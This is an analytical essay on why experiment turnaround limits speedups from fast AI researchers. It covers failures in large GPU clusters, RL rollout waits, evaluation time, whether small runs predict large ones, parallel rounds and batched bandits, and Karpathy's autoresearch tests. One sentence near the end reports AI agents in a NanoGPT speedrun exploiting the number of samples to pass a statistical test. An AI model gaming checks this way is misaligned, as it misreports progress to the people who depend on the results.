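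*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster that spans several buildings. A message between buildings takes 30 times as long to arrive as one between chips in the same rack. Meta therefore keeps the chips that communicate most closely in one building, in groups of several thousand, and exchanges only gradients between groups. A normal training step took about 20 seconds, so communication did not prevent training at this scale. Frequent hardware failures were a much bigger problem.

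### Failures and restarts

In conventional training, all the chips work in lockstep, and if one fails, they all go back to the last saved copy of the model. At Meta, a job on about 32,000 GPUs spent 95% to 97% of its time on useful training. With 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues expected a failure every 18 minutes and a recovery time of up to ten minutes. At worst, that leaves 8 minutes in 18, or 44%, for training, so ten days' worth of training would take about 23 days.

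Their remedy is to restart only the group that contains the failed chip while the others continue. This cuts the delay to three minutes and raises useful training time from 44% to 80%, so the same run would take 12.5 days. Even if training speed otherwise grew in proportion to the number of chips, going from 32,000 to 100,000 chips would make a run only 1.4 times faster with 44% useful training time, compared with 2.6 times faster with 80%.

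Much of the delay can be the time it takes to notice that something is wrong. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that active monitoring detects common faults within a minute, and some within two seconds. Without monitoring, most of these faults would leave the job hanging for about ten minutes, until a standard time limit expired.

Faults that corrupt calculations without stopping the job are the hardest to find. At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by such faults to seven machines, and the investigations took from several hours to several days. This was mostly diagnostic work, so faster thinking could shorten delays within an experiment as well as the work between experiments.

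Failures matter less for small experiments. At ByteDance, jobs on fewer than 100 GPUs typically started only once.

### Waiting for attempts in reinforcement learning

In pretraining, the training text already exists, but in reinforcement learning the model has to produce its own material. It attempts a problem, usually several times, a program scores the attempts, and an update makes the successful kinds more likely. The laboratory can run many attempts at once, but it can't split a single attempt between machines to finish it sooner, because each token depends on the ones before it.

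Suppose an attempt is 100,000 tokens long and the model writes 50 tokens per second, close to the speed of GPT-6 Astra. The attempt then takes 33 minutes. If a run makes 500 updates one after another, and each waits for attempts of this length, the run takes 11.6 days. At 500 tokens per second, it takes 1.2 days.

The cycle formula underestimates the speedup for this kind of experiment because it assumes that e stays fixed when s rises. With three days of thinking and a fixed 11.6-day run, thinking ten times faster shortens the cycle by a factor of only 1.23. But if the tenfold gain comes from faster text generation, and the laboratory uses the same technique in training, the run also becomes ten times shorter, and so does the whole cycle. Working through the night or needing fewer tokens to reach a conclusion also raises s, but neither shortens the run.

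In practice the gain is smaller, because generating attempts is only part of each update. *DORA* (2026) puts this part at 50% to 80% of the time, so generating text ten times faster would make each update 1.8 to 3.6 times faster. If the attempts involve running programs, the time spent running them doesn't shrink either.

The slowest attempts cause a disproportionate share of the wait. When a batch contains attempts of different lengths, most of the chips sit idle while the longest attempts finish. According to *Seer* (2025), this last phase can take up nearly half of the total generation time. A laboratory also can't work out how long a run will take from its settings alone. In *Frontier Learning* (2026), several training methods used the same number of updates and attempts but took substantially different amounts of time. One run with responses of only about 1,400 tokens took 28.5 hours.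 Some methods took longer partly because of abilities that the model gained during training.

Asynchronous training avoids much of this idle time. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a setup in which one set of machines generates attempts continuously. Another updates the model as soon as enough attempts are ready, then sends out the new version without stopping the generation. In the example, if there were enough machines to complete a batch every two minutes, 500 updates would take about 17 hours instead of 11.6 days. But each attempt would still take 33 minutes, so the model would be learning from attempts that a version about 17 updates older had started.

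Learning from such stale attempts can slow training or make it collapse. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) found that a larger gap between versions slows early learning. Filtering out stale attempts improved results on six mathematical tests while keeping the time advantage. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) varied how often the generating machines received the new version, and found that the largest safe adjustment per update was roughly inversely proportional to the interval. Doubling the interval therefore roughly halves how much each update can safely change the model, so the run may need more updates. Smaller adjustments don't always prevent collapse and sometimes only delay it.

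Another way to reduce the wait, mentioned in *DORA*, is to start more attempts than necessary and discard those that take too long, but the model might have learned from those long attempts. Researchers can also pause long attempts at each update and let the new version of the model continue them. *Seer* keeps the updates strictly in order and speeds up individual attempts with speculative decoding, in which a quick method drafts several tokens and the model checks them all at once. It reports that many practitioners still prefer to train in strict order, despite the longer wait, because the results are more stable.

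### Evaluation

A researcher learns little from a trained model until tests show whether the change worked. A laboratory with enough machines can run all the tasks in a test at once and repeat each one several times to average out luck, but the test still takes at least as long as its longest task.

The wait is moderate for ordinary office projects. Claude Fable 5 averages just under half an hour per task, so a hundred tasks would take about two days if run one after another, or perhaps an hour or two if run in parallel, depending on the slowest task. Faster generation also shortens this wait, because the model spends most of that time writing. A model that wrote ten times faster would finish a task in under six minutes.

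Tests of research ability are harder to speed up because the model under test may have to train another model. If that training takes eight hours, the evaluation takes at least eight hours, no matter how fast the model is or how many machines are used. As AI systems get better at long tasks, laboratories need longer tests to tell them apart, so evaluation may take up a growing share of turnaround time.

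A laboratory can test saved copies of a model while training continues, so that only the final test adds to the wait. It can also use the early results to decide whether to end a run. Li and colleagues report that when teams at ByteDance test ways to refine a finished base model, they stop a job that does not quickly produce an improvement and move on to the next idea.

### Why better algorithms have not made the largest runs short

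Better algorithms make an experiment of a given scale quicker. A method that learns from less data needs fewer steps, and a smaller model that performs equally well needs less time per step. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites Epoch AI's estimate that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months. If it halves every eight months, the same result takes an eighth of the computation after two years. If the whole saving were used to shorten the run, the two-day run in the example would take six hours, and the ceiling on the speedup from faster thinking would rise from 2.5 to 13.

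Laboratories have often chosen to train larger models instead. Larger models tend to have new abilities, and Forethought argues that these have recently added much more to AI's usefulness than cheaper versions of existing abilities have. Exceptions include OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly made an existing model faster and cheaper.

A laboratory can also split an efficiency gain between shorter runs and larger models. In one of Forethought's examples, training runs take two months and efficiency improves by a factor of 30. The laboratory uses a factor of 3 to shorten the run to about 20 days and the remaining factor of 10 to train a larger model. On this view, laboratories choose the length of a large run by weighing the value of finishing early against current and near-future prices of computing power. If AI research sped up a great deal, a model that took months to train would soon be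 out of date, so laboratories would have good reason to prefer shorter runs. Forethought acknowledges that shortening runs might not work, since progress may depend on long runs that laboratories cannot keep shortening.

The argument that efficiency gains shorten experiments is more convincing for small experiments than for the largest ones. A researcher who repeats last year's test can finish it sooner. A near-frontier experiment has to keep up with the largest current models, so it takes as long as before when the gains go into larger models.

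Experiments may also take longer because researchers habitually run them at large scale. In Patel's interview *Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer*, Shazeer, who has worked on Google's Gemini models, says that everyone seems to want to run their experiment at the maximum scale, and calls this "a human problem". Dean, Google's chief scientist, recommends testing ideas at a thousandth of the scale and scaling up the promising ones. This works only if small runs predict the results of large ones.

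### How turnaround changes the way people work

Dean has long argued that turnaround time affects which experiments people attempt, as well as how many they finish. In a 2017 talk, *Scaling Machine Learning with TensorFlow*, he grouped experiments by how long they take. Experiments that finish within minutes or hours allow interactive research, in which researchers can use each result to decide what to ask next. Waits of one to four days are tolerable, but researchers replace interactivity with many experiments run in parallel. When experiments take one to four weeks, researchers run only high-value ones and progress stalls. He advised against even trying experiments that take more than a month.

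In the lecture *Jeff Dean on Building Intelligent Systems with Large Scale Deep Learning*, Dean said that research has a "very different qualitative feel" when an experiment takes a month instead of minutes or hours. His team put much of its effort into tools and infrastructure to cut experiments on some problems to minutes or hours. Li and colleagues describe the same effect with shorter delays at ByteDance, where engineers can't iterate quickly if they have to wait through a long start-up after every change, even if each wait lasts only minutes.

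These are the judgements of experienced people, and none is backed by a measurement of the harm to research. Dean's categories are also nine years old, and laboratories have since completed many successful runs that took longer than a month. But the categories are still a plausible description of day-to-day experiments, and they suggest what a faster researcher might face.

At s = 50, a system can do as much thinking in one hour as a person does in about two days. A one-hour run, which a person could treat as interactive, would therefore belong in Dean's second category, where researchers rely on parallel experiments. An eight-hour run would correspond to more than two weeks, and the two-day run in the example to more than three months. Even a seven-minute start-up would correspond to nearly six hours. An AI system does not get bored and can work on something else while it waits, so it need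 not give up on long experiments as a person might. But it would have much stronger reasons than a person to plan several experiments at once and to avoid unnecessary runs.

Dean told Patel that laboratories could perhaps explore ideas 100 times faster if researchers guided an automated search instead of managing each experiment by hand. Shazeer replied that "the one thing that doesn't speed up is experiments at the largest scale". A laboratory has the resources for only one such run at a time, so when something unexpected happens, researchers must work out the cause from a single example. Dean proposed using more and better hardware.

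## Choosing fewer and shorter experiments

The ceiling on the speedup applies only if a fast researcher runs the same experiments as a slow one. At 50 times human speed, an AI system can do 100 researcher-days of planning, checking and analysis during a two-day run. If some of that work makes a later experiment shorter or unnecessary, the project can finish sooner than the ceiling implies.

Suppose a project consists of ten consecutive cycles like the running example. It takes 50 days at human speed and 20.6 days at s = 50. Suppose also that six cycles with one-day runs would reach the same result with better choices.

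| Plan | Days at human speed | Days at s = 10 | Days at s = 50 | Speedup at s = 50, compared with 50 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten cycles, two-day runs | 50 | 23 | 20.6 | 2.4 |
| Six cycles, two-day runs | 30 | 13.8 | 12.4 | 4.0 |
| Ten cycles, one-day runs | 40 | 13 | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Six cycles, one-day runs | 24 | 7.8 | 6.4 | 7.9 |

Faster thinking alone makes the project 2.4 times faster, and the change of experiments makes it a further 3.2 times faster. In general, if N cycles become n and the turnaround of each falls from e to e′, then

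speedup = N(h + e) / (n(h/s + e′)).

With infinitely fast thinking, the better plan would take six days, so the maximum speedup rises from 2.5 to 8.3. A person following the same plan would also finish sooner, in 24 days instead of 50, but working out the plan might take them too long to be worthwhile. The six cycles and one-day runs are assumptions, and how realistic they are depends on what a researcher can do with so much extra thinking.

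### Thinking during the wait

A researcher at speed s can do s researcher-days of thinking in one day. Extra thought therefore saves time overall whenever it takes fewer than s researcher-days for each day of waiting it removes. For example, a week of planning that removes one day of waiting sets a person back six days, but at s = 50 that planning takes only 3.4 hours, so it saves most of a day.

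Thinking done while an earlier experiment is running adds no time to the cycle, as long as it does not depend on that experiment's result. If the experiment has two possible outcomes, the researcher can prepare a follow-up for each and launch the right one when the result arrives. This saves an AI system at s = 50 at most an hour and a half per cycle, but it saves people much more. Someone who can do two of the three days of thinking during the previous run finishes a cycle in three days instead of five, and an AI system that runs the same experiments at s = 50 is then only 1.5 times as fast. For the AI system, the wait is mainly useful for finding better experiments.

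AI researchers' thinking uses chips that could otherwise run experiments. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* assumes that the AI researchers take up a fifth of the laboratory's compute. A commenter on that piece notes that the same chips can do either job, so a laboratory need not leave them idle while it decides what to try. The commenter thinks the more important question is how much the extra thought improves the next set of experiments.

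### Mistakes and failed runs

The simplest way to save time is to avoid runs that produce nothing. Suppose a bug ruins one in three two-day runs and nobody notices until the end. A usable result then takes 1.5 runs on average, or three days of waiting instead of two. If five days of careful review cut the failure rate to one in twenty, the average wait would fall to 2.1 days. A person would spend five days on the review to save less than one day of waiting. At s = 50, the same review takes 2.4 hours and saves about 21 hours of waiting.

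In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), researchers from AI companies discussed what should count as a bug. A broad definition included experiments that answer a misguided question because the researcher misunderstood the problem and realized it only after seeing the results. One researcher said that avoiding such subtle errors would bring a significant gain. Catching bugs helps the largest runs less, because teams usually try them at a smaller scale first.

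A researcher can also stop a run that is going badly. If half of all two-day runs fail and the failure is visible after half a day, stopping those runs cuts the average wait to 1.25 days. Ten cycles at s = 50 then take 13.1 days instead of 20.6. Li and colleagues reported that teams at ByteDance already stop unpromising jobs. A fast AI system could study each run continuously and in much more detail.

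Successive halving is a systematic way to do this when a researcher has many variants of one idea to compare, such as sixteen mixtures of training data. All sixteen begin training. After three hours, the researcher stops the eight with the worst scores and lets the rest continue to six hours, then halves the number again, and so on until one is left.

| Step | Variants still running | Each trained up to | Machine-hours added |
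|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 3 hours | 48 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 hours | 24 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 hours | 24 |
| 4 | 2 | 24 hours | 24 |
| 5 | 1 | 48 hours | 24 |

The whole comparison takes 144 machine-hours, while training all sixteen variants for two days would take 768. The time saved depends on the number of machines. With four machines, the comparison takes two and a half days instead of eight. With sixteen, it takes two days either way because the winner still has to finish its run, although the researcher could accept the leading variant after one day.

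Step 1 may stop a variant that learns slowly at first but would have finished best. A fast researcher can reduce this risk by looking at more than the scores. At s = 50, the first three hours of training give six researcher-days to study how each variant is learning. The researcher can also save a copy of every stopped model and resume training it if later evidence favours it.

### Learning more from each run

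Suppose a training method has failed, and there are sixteen equally likely causes. Testing them one at a time takes 8.4 runs on average. Four runs are enough if each rules out half of the remaining causes, and two are enough if the measurements from each run can separate the remaining causes into four groups. With two-day runs, the wait falls from 17 days to 8 or 4. Designing such a run means working out in advance how each of the sixteen causes would affect the measurements. That is a lot of thinking for a person, but at s = 50 it can easily be done during one earlier run.

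Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), a position paper, argues for roughly this kind of experiment. Researchers would work out which patterns of behaviour an idea predicts in modern models, then test for those patterns instead of trying to beat a benchmark. Such tests should need only modest computing resources. They can show that an idea is right about how models learn, but a laboratory would still need to find out whether the idea improves a large model by enough to matter.

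Some questions need no training run. If a new program is meant to perform the same calculation as the old one but faster, a mathematical proof can show that the trained model would be the same, and a few steps on the real hardware show whether the program is faster. Other questions may already be answered in the records of past experiments. One of Forethought's interviewees expected AI researchers to log every experiment, with the reasons for it and the lessons from it. Another doubted that past experiments give much guidance about what to try next.

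Researchers can also improve a model without retraining it, for example by finding better prompts or better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that compute holds back progress only if it blocks all such routes, because a laboratory can switch to whichever one makes the best use of plentiful thinking. He notes that, at the extreme, enough AI researchers could simulate an experiment by doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. This would be very wasteful, but it shows that thought can replace experiments in principle. A researcher who takes one of these routes still has to wait for evaluations.

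### How much research taste can save

Greenblatt has suggested that much better research taste and perfect implementation could make a fixed amount of compute more than 100 times as useful. He extrapolates from differences between people. He thinks the best employee of an AI company is probably ten times better at using compute than the median one, so an AI system two such gaps above the best employee would be 10 × 10, or 100, times better than that employee. He sees no sign that the gains tail off within the human range.

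Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every employee were as good as the top one instead of the median one. The median answer was six times. The guesses covered ability in general, including coding, so they are weak evidence of how much taste alone matters.

Making compute 100 times as useful would not necessarily make a project 100 times faster. If perfect taste reduced the ten experiments in the example to one two-day run, the project would take 2.06 days at s = 50, a speedup of 24. For a speedup of 100, that run would have to take less than eleven hours. Researchers would probably use much of a hundredfold gain to answer more questions with the same hardware.

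One of Forethought's interviewees took almost the opposite view. The researcher said that choosing experiments is a crucial skill, but that many people are already excellent at it and noise in the results limits how good anyone can get. One interviewee's gut reaction was that near-optimal experimental design would not be "that much better than what competent researchers already do".

Two training runs that differ only in their random starting point give slightly different scores. Suppose a new method improves the score by one standard deviation of this noise. The researcher then needs about eight runs of the new method and eight of the old for the difference to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a result seriously. If the improvement is half as large, the researcher needs 32 of each. Thinking longer about the same scores does not reduce these numbers, but better experimental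 design sometimes can. For example, giving both methods the same starting point and the same data in the same order reduces the number of runs needed, but only if it makes their scores rise and fall together.

Noise is also a problem for Greenblatt's extrapolation. Some of the researchers who seem best at using compute have probably been lucky, so the real gap in taste may be smaller than it looks. If the gap is a factor of five instead of ten, the same reasoning gives 25 instead of 100. But the noise argument mainly applies to small improvements. A method that halves the computation needed for a given result should stand out after a run or two, and noise doesn't justify continuing experiments that have bugs or are based on misguided questions.

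Taste may also depend on experience that a fast thinker lacks. Another commenter on the slow-corporations essay suspects that the returns to thinking longer about an experiment's design are "quite harsh", and that researchers acquire taste mostly by running experiments. In the running example, a person gets a new result every five days, but a system with s = 50 gets one every 103 researcher-days, so it has far less evidence per day of thought. It can partly make up for this by studying results from the whole laboratory, which few people have time to do.

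A participant in the online discussion *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction* argues that even a large number of very fast AI systems might not be much use if they choose experiments badly, and that people might still have to choose the experiments. In the ten-cycle project, waiting a day in each cycle for a person's decision would add ten days.

### Whether small runs predict large ones

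Moving to smaller runs could save more time than any of these methods. On the same chips, a run with a hundredth of the computation would take half an hour instead of two days, if the smaller model kept the chips equally busy. Forethought's interviewees guessed that a laboratory running experiments at a smaller scale wherever possible would speed up its experimental work by anywhere from 5% to a factor of ten.

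Small runs can mislead. Sholto Douglas, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, told Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that researchers have long lists of ideas, which they test at several scales, extending the trend to the size they care about. They never know whether the trend will hold, and some changes that help small models hurt large ones. Patel suggested that for every smooth curve in a published report there are many runs whose curves went flat, and Douglas agreed.

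A new method's advantage in small tests can vanish as computation grows. Suppose a model's error is proportional to C^−0.05 with the old method and 0.95 × C^−0.04 with the new one, where C is the amount of computation and C = 1 is the smallest test. The new method's error is 5% lower at C = 1, but the two errors are equal at about C = 169, and beyond that the old method's error is lower.

| Computation | Error with the new method, compared with the old |
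|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% lower |
| 10 | 2.8% lower |
| 100 | 0.5% lower |
| 1,000 | 1.8% higher |

A researcher who tests only at the smallest scale adopts the wrong method. Tests at scales of 1, 10 and 100 show that method's advantage shrinking, and together they use about a ninth of the full run's computation. But the differences are only two or three per cent, so noise of one per cent in each comparison would make the trend hard to see.

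Some methods have no measurable effect in small models. Interviewees gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may do nothing for GPT-2, an older and much weaker model. Davidson raised the same example in the comments on the slow-corporations essay, and doubted that any number of experiments on models like GPT-2 would have led to tool use or today's reasoning models.

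This obstacle may shrink as algorithms improve, because these examples depend on the model's ability, and reaching a given level of ability takes less and less compute. In the scenario of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a laboratory with automated researchers could perhaps train a model of roughly GPT-4's quality in a week on 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It could then use small runs to test many methods that once required a very large one. Small runs would still not be enough to test methods that work only in more capable models.

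Epoch AI found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed for training by a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale. Multi-query attention, a later change to the same design, did not reduce it. Epoch AI concludes that some advances show their full benefit only in large models. One reply is that careful analysis of trends in smaller runs might have been enough to find these advances, and that they are unusually large and so tell us little about the many small ones. Both sides are arguing from a handful of cases.

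The running example shows roughly how reliable small runs need to be. Suppose the six one-day runs are small-scale tests, and the laboratory then confirms the finding with a two-day run at the original scale. The project takes 8.4 days at s = 50, a speedup of 5.9. If the larger run confirms the finding only half the time, and the team starts again after each failure, the project takes 16.8 days on average and the speedup falls to 3.0. Starting with small runs is faster on average than the original plan, which takes 20.6 days, as long as the larger run confirms the finding more than 41% of the time. This assumes that the original plan always works.

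Douglas thought laboratories also need regular large runs to catch methods that do not scale. Researchers who keep improving small models may drift towards such methods, and only a large run reveals this. Some long waits would therefore remain, however good the small experiments are.

### Near-frontier experiments

A sceptic can turn this into a limit on the whole laboratory. Better algorithms let a laboratory run more experiments on the same hardware, provided the models in those experiments stay equally capable. But if the experiments that matter are near-frontier ones, at close to the scale of the largest current models, better algorithms may not help. Davidson states this objection and gives it a simple form. If a near-frontier experiment uses 1% as much compute as the largest training run, then

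number of near-frontier experiments = 100 × total compute / compute for the largest run.

A laboratory with enough compute for five of its largest runs a year could instead do 500 experiments that each use a hundredth of the compute of a largest run. If its total compute and the compute used by its largest run both grow tenfold, the number is still 500. More efficient algorithms and faster thinking don't change it either.

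Davidson replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from runs that use ever smaller fractions of the laboratory's compute, which brings back the dispute about scale. He also argues that if near-frontier experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed down over the past decade. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute in that time, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments fell.

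The historical argument is weaker than it seems because one laboratory's compute can grow at a different rate from the world's. A commenter on Davidson's article pointed out that a company that now spends $100 million on a model instead of $1 million could still use half of its training compute for 500 experiments at a thousandth of full scale. Davidson believes that the largest runs have also grown faster than laboratories' own compute, but is not confident. The number of researchers has grown too, which could have hidden a slowdown.

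Greenblatt questions why an experiment's closeness to the current frontier should matter at all, since researchers still use transformers and other methods learned from the much smaller models of the past. Another participant in the discussion replied that the old gains do accumulate, but that each new one takes more resources. They guessed that companies usually test new training methods at no less than a hundredth of the final scale, but admitted having no first-hand evidence.

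Greenblatt also proposes getting around the limit by making the largest training run smaller. A laboratory with automated researchers could cap that run at about 10^25 operations, perhaps a thousandth of what it could otherwise manage within about five years. It could then run many much shorter experiments close to that scale. Davidson found this plausible, and asked why a laboratory would not accept a model ten times smaller if progress at that scale were 100 times faster.

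Greenblatt equates the thousandfold reduction in compute to losing a little over four years of progress in algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed to reach a given performance halves every eight months, which would make the loss 6.6 years. If research at the smaller scale went ten times as fast, the laboratory would catch up with a rival at the old scale in about six to nine months. If it went only twice as fast, catching up would take between four and seven years. Both calculations assume that the methods the laboratory needs show some effect at the smaller scale.

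## Running experiments side by side

A laboratory with enough hardware can run many experiments at once, and a fast researcher can use this in two ways. The researcher can work on other projects while one experiment runs, which gets more done in total but does not produce any single result sooner. The researcher can also start several experiments together instead of one after another. This can finish a single project sooner, but none of those experiments can build on the results of the others.

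### Filling the wait with other projects

Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, shows how many experiments a researcher needs in order to stay busy. In any steady process, the average number of items inside equals the average rate at which they pass through, multiplied by the average time each spends there. For a laboratory,

experiments in flight = throughput × turnaround,

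where "in flight" means submitted but not yet finished.

In the running example, a researcher at s = 50 spends 0.06 days thinking about each experiment and so can handle 16.7 a day. Each experiment takes two days, so the researcher needs about 33 running at once to avoid waiting. The number falls to 6.7 at s = 10 and to 0.67 at human speed, where a second project is enough to keep a person busy while an experiment runs.

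With 34 projects, the system at s = 50 completes 50 times as many experiments as a fully busy person. But each project still takes 2.06 days per cycle, so it moves only 2.43 times as fast as it would with a person working on nothing else. Adding more projects slows all of them. With 100 projects, the system returns to each one every six days, so each moves more slowly than it would with a person working on it full-time.

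The hardware also limits throughput. If a laboratory has room for only ten two-day experiments at once, a single researcher at s = 15 can already keep it busy. A faster researcher can use the extra time only to choose experiments better.

### Replacing a sequence with rounds

A round is a batch of experiments that start together, and the researcher reads all the results before choosing the next batch. Working in rounds involves less waiting than running experiments one at a time, but it usually takes more experiments.

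Suppose a project has four steps, each of which depends on the result of the one before, and every experiment takes two days and has two possible outcomes. The researcher can list every experiment the project might need: one for the first step, two for the second, four for the third and eight for the fourth, or 15 in total. Running all 15 in one round cuts the wait from eight days to two, although 11 of the results will be irrelevant. As a compromise, the researcher can run two rounds of three experiments, with each round covering two steps, in four days. For a project with ten steps, a single round would need 1,023 experiments. The method fails if a result suggests an experiment that nobody listed.

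Some experiments done in sequence could run at the same time. In the earlier example of a failed training method, four runs found the cause among sixteen by halving the list each time. If a run can test any chosen group of eight causes, the researcher can instead number the causes in binary and use each run to test the eight that have a 1 in a particular digit. All four runs can then start together, and no extra runs are needed.

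Most searches fall between these cases. Suppose a researcher wants the best value of one setting, and results get steadily worse on either side of that value. Ten tests in sequence, each placed according to the results so far, can narrow the range to 1/89 of its original width. Ten evenly spaced tests in a single round narrow it only to 2/11. The table compares plans that all narrow the range about as far as the ten sequential tests do. It assumes two-day runs, unlimited machines and one researcher who, at human speed, needs three days of thinking for every test.

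| Plan | Tests | Days spent waiting | Total days at human speed | Total days at s = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tests in sequence | 10 | 20 | 50 | 20.6 |
| Three rounds of 8 | 24 | 6 | 78 | 7.4 |
| Two rounds of 18 | 36 | 4 | 112 | 6.2 |
| One round of 177 | 177 | 2 | 533 | 12.6 |

For a person, the sequence is the quickest plan, because preparing the extra tests takes longer than waiting for results. At s = 50, two rounds are more than three times as fast as the sequence. This is a speedup of 8.1 over the person's 50 days, whereas the limit for a researcher who runs the same ten tests is 2.5. Two rounds use 3.6 times as much computation as the sequence.

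Each test needs little thought when the tests differ only in a single number, so large rounds are attractive to people as well as to fast thinkers. Large rounds are harder to prepare when every test needs its own code and checks, and a fast thinker gains most from them in that case.

### How few rounds can be enough

Statisticians have studied a simple version of this problem, mostly with clinical trials in mind. In these trials, doctors treat patients in groups and see one group's results before designing the next. In *Batched bandit problems*, Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015) asked how much such a trial loses by learning only between groups. They used the multi-armed bandit, a standard model in which a decision maker repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average rewards. They measured the loss as regret, the total reward lost by not always choosing the better option.

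The method tries both options equally often in each round until a statistical test, applied between rounds, shows that one is clearly better. It then uses only that option. If the test is still inconclusive before the last round, the method picks the option with the higher average so far.

With T trials and no limit on the number of rounds, the best possible guarantee is regret of about √T, however close the two options are. With M rounds, Perchet and colleagues prove a guarantee of about T to the power 1/(2 − 2^(1−M)). The table lists the M-round guarantee for a million trials, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

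| Rounds | Guaranteed regret, roughly |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 1,250 |
| No limit | 1,000 |

Running a million trials in five rounds works almost as well as deciding each trial separately. The number of rounds needed to match separate decisions grows extremely slowly, like log log T, where T is the number of trials. A stricter standard requires the method to lose less when one option is far better than the other, as a fully sequential method would. The number of rounds this takes grows like log T, which is about 14 for a million trials. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) extends both results to any number of options, and *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) covers other versions of the model, including one in which the rewards need not follow a fixed pattern.

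These results are encouraging for a laboratory with a list of variants to compare, but research breaks most of the assumptions behind them. The theory assumes that the options are fixed and known at the start, whereas an experiment often matters because it suggests something new to try. It also assumes that each option has a constant average reward, but the value of one change to a training method can depend on which other changes the team has already adopted. Finally, the theory allows rounds of any size, and a laboratory may not have enough machines to run large ones.

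Regret counts every trial of the worse option, because a patient received it. A laboratory is better placed, because it mainly wants to find the best method and a failed run uses only computing time.

A project may need few rounds of experiments to choose from a given list of options, but it needs at least one more round each time the findings lead researchers to add an option. The bandit results don't show how often that happens.

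### Autoresearch on one GPU

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, released autoresearch, a small working example of automated research. It gives an AI coding agent 630 lines of code that train a small language model (Kahn, 2026, *‘The Karpathy Loop’*). The agent edits the code, trains the model for a fixed time and checks the result. In two days it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Together, these improvements cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by 11%.

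Each test trains a model for five minutes, and the agent keeps its change if the model predicts unseen text better than before. (At that rate, one GPU could finish only 576 tests in 48 hours, so some of the 700 probably crashed early, or the two days are approximate.) SkyPilot, a project that makes open-source software for launching computing jobs, describes a typical cycle in which the agent spends about 30 seconds editing the code, five minutes waiting for the training run, and another 30 seconds reading the result and planning the next test. That makes six minutes per cycle, or about ten tests an hour.

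Even if the agent thought infinitely fast, it could do only 12 tests an hour, 1.2 times its current rate. The agent already gets most of the benefit of fast thinking. If a person needed half an hour to think about each test, the person's cycle would last 35 minutes. The agent would already be 5.8 times as fast as the person, and faster thinking could raise that to at most 7 times.

### Autoresearch on sixteen GPUs

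SkyPilot then gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 16 GPUs for the same task. SkyPilot told the agent to submit each experiment and move on to the next idea without waiting for the result. In eight hours, the agent submitted about 910 experiments in waves of 10 to 13, and about 700 gave valid results. The model's error, measured in bits per byte of text, fell from 1.003 to 0.974.

The agent's most useful wave tested six model widths at once. The trend was clear after five minutes, and the widest practical model beat every adjustment the agent had made until then. SkyPilot suggests that an agent working in sequence might have tried one slightly wider model, seen no improvement and moved on. The agent could also test combinations, such as three values of one setting with four of another, to notice when two changes worked well only together.

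According to SkyPilot, the 16 GPUs reached their best result in about 8 hours, nine times faster than the 72 hours one GPU would have needed. This is a vendor's test of its own product, and the 72 hours come from a simulation. The 16 GPUs also ran about nine times as many tests an hour (90 against 10), so the simulation seems to assume that a sequential agent would have run the same tests one after another. A real sequential agent could have used each result to skip some tests, which would make the true speedup smaller, or it could have got stuck, as SkyPilot suggests, which would make it larger. Measuring the true speedup would require at least one real sequential run, and preferably several.

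Little's law gives a rough estimate of how many of the 16 GPUs were busy. Running 90 five-minute tests an hour occupies an average of 7.5 GPUs, and even if all 910 submissions had run for the full five minutes, the average would have been only 9.5. To keep every GPU training, the agent would have had to submit a test every 19 seconds, but it submitted one about every 32 seconds. If the agent's own pace limited submissions, thinking faster could have raised throughput by a factor of up to 1.7, compared with 1.2 on one GPU, so more hardware makes faster thinking more valuable, at least for throughput.

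The gains shrank quickly during the night.

| Tests | Error at the end | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| First 200 or so | 0.981 | 0.022 |
| 200 to 420 | 0.977 | 0.004 |
| 420 to 560 | 0.975 | 0.002 |
| 560 to 700 | 0.974 | 0.001 |
| 700 to 910 | 0.974 | Almost none |

Running experiments in parallel on different GPUs also made their scores harder to compare than they would have been on a single machine. Three of the GPUs were H200s, which were faster than the other 13 and completed more training steps in five minutes. The same code scored about 0.005 better on them, more than the agent gained in the second half of the night. The agent noticed this and began to screen ideas on the slower GPUs and confirm the best on the faster ones. But if the starting score of 1.003 came from a slower GPU, about a sixth of the total improvement was due to hardware.

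In a large round, a variant is also more likely to win by luck. If sixteen variants are all as good as the original, the best of them will still score about 1.8 standard deviations of noise above it on average. Running the winner again helps correct for this, but adds a round. The company Prime Intellect ran into a related problem when it let two AI agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. In earlier runs, the agents had exploited the number of samples to pass the statistical test, so the company accepted a record only if the average of eight runs beat the target by a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand attempts.

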